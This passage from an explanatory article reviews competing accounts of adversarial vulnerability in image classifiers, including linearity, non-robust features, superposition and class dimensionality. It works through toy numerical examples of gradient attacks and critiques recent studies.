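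This is another possible reason why different networks give the same wrong labels, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to linear behaviour. Buckner also finds the explanation convincing, and suggests that people may miss these features because our eyesight is too coarse or we cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. We may still perceive them to some extent, though. In an experiment Buckner describes, people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images.

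### Where a linear model's weights come from

Ilyas and colleagues say that linearity is "not sufficient to fully characterize the phenomena observed in practice". They point to adversarial examples that violate local linearity and to classifiers that are less linear but no more robust. These are good objections to linearity as a complete explanation, but it is compatible with an explanation based on non-robust features. Linearity explains how many small changes add up given the trained weights, and non-robust features explain why training would produce such weights.

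They do conflict over the main cause. A linear classifier can be robust on one dataset and easy to fool on another, and in the two-number example a linear classifier becomes eight times easier to fool because the data contain a second feature it can use. The classifiers are linear in every case, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

### More features than dimensions

Networks may also be vulnerable because of how they store features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer produces. Features stored at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 such directions. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied how small networks store more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes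 the values the network computes for others. This interference does little harm if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task whose correct answers are known exactly. In the simplest version, each input has one number per class, and the correct class is the one with the largest number. The network uses one linear layer to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and another to compute the class scores.

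Suppose such a network stores three classes in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and uses the same directions to read them out. The third direction has a positive dot product with the first and a negative one with the second.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Scores | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Input after attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
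| Scores after attack | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The attacker changed only the number for class 3. Class 2 still has the largest input, so it is still the correct answer, but the network now chooses class 1. With three dimensions and three directions at right angles, this change would not have affected the first two scores.

### Predicting the direction of an attack

If W is the first layer's weight matrix, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions that read out classes 1 and 2, the best ℓ2 attack from class 2 to class 1 is proportional to

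Wᵀ(w₁ − w₂).

In the example this is (1, −1, 1.41), so the attack changes the number for class 3 most, although neither class 1 nor class 2 should depend on that number.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. A variant with a bias and a ReLU on the class scores gave the same values for the two larger sizes. They left out the smallest size because some of its ReLUs switched off permanently during training.

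This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so it holds for any linear network, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The ReLU variant is also a weak test, because the compressed layer stays linear and an active ReLU passes the gradient through unchanged.

Varying the amount of superposition is more informative. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example all failed. With only two dimensions in that layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though adding classes also makes the task harder.

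In the same networks, linearity did not guarantee that attacks transferred. When the input numbers were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights learned different arrangements of directions, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. All the networks were linear, so the difference came from the data. Stevinson and colleagues say that their work "refines" the linear account, because linearity makes gradient attacks possible while interference determines which directions are sensitive.

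### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, when this layer had two dimensions, the overlap between class directions largely predicted how an attack changed the scores of other classes (a correlation of 0.89), but it predicted little when the layer had ten (0.16).

However, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten did not make the networks robust. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in the last layer therefore affects how an attack works, but most of these networks' vulnerability must come from somewhere else, possibly superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

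Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the primary cause. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a linear layer, then reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. They trained 30 versions, varying how often features were active in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Versions with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so something else, perhaps the arrangement of the features, must matter too.

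Because they could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier, they fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary, which should be harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks better. This fits their account, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, even if the features overlapped just as much.

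### Whether single neurons mix concepts

Researchers believed in superposition partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Two studies in late 2026 questioned this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for such neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and blamed the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November), Shone and Dunlap found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

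Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it is still disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total.

These findings weaken the claim that superposition is everywhere, and therefore the case that it is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. If each feature in a layer had its own neuron, the features would be at right angles to each other. But features can still overlap where a network compresses them into a smaller space. For example, a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles, even if each neuron represents a single feature.

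### How many dimensions a class fills

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. It argues that if this set spreads through nearly all of image space, every photograph must be close to an image that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class.

To sample the set for "cat", the researchers start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that makes "cat" more likely, keeping all pixels within the valid range. They stop once the network is more than 90% confident. With enough samples, they find the variances λ along perpendicular directions and compute the participation ratio,

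(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

Equal variances in four directions give 4. Variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6, since most of the variation lies in one direction. The participation ratios were approximately:

| Network | Dimensions in an image | Network's class | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 |
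| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |

For CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, the dimension was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions. Most samples looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced a few that people could recognise, such as a deer or a horse.

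The correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Strictly speaking, the set has full dimension for every network, because if a network is 95% confident about an image, its confidence stays above 90% for all sufficiently small changes in any direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on how the researchers find them. Uniform noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, with a variance of 1/12 (about 0.08). A small change to the noise is enough to fool a vulnerable network, so its samples remain mostly noise. The samples from ordinary networks had variances of around 0.1 in nearly every direction. Vulnerability may therefore cause the high dimension, at least in part.

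The paper supports its causal claim with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the length of the longest change that the usual CIFAR-10 max-norm budget allows.

A classifier can also be robust when its classes are high-dimensional. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for black and white half-images has no adversarial examples, even though each class fills half of image space and has all 10,000 dimensions. Every linear classifier divides space this way, so we would also expect large, high-dimensional classes under the linear account.

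### Testing the objection about iterative attacks

The same paper argues against the linear account on the grounds that iterative attacks work better than a single step. This objection is sound for two classes with exactly linear scores, but with three classes an iterative attack can outperform a single step even if every score is exactly linear.

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by a and b, each between −1 and 1 in units of the budget. The correct class always scores 6, class B scores 5a + 2b, and class C scores 2 − 0.5b.

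| | a | b | Correct class | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| After FGSM | 1 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| After an iterative attack | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 |

At the original image, class C is more likely than B, so the loss gradient favours lowering *b*. FGSM lowers *b* for the whole step and fails. An iterative attack starts the same way, but raising *a* soon makes B more likely. After about a quarter of the budget, the gradient for *b* changes sign, and the attack eventually succeeds. The softmax loss creates this advantage by changing which wrong class most affects the gradient.

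This effect probably does not explain the whole gap in deep networks, whose scores also change slope within the perturbation budget. Gorton and Lewis counted the active sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage of ResNet18. Unaltered images activated 126 features on average, FGSM examples 128, and PGD examples 351, so PGD's extra steps put the network in a very different internal state.

As the three-class example shows, the success of iterative attacks does not by itself rule out exactly linear scores. It also fits the weaker claim that the initial gradient is often enough to fool a network. The dimension account does not explain the gap between single-step and iterative attacks any better. A two-class linear model assigns a full-dimensional half of image space to each class, yet a single step works as well against it as a hundred.
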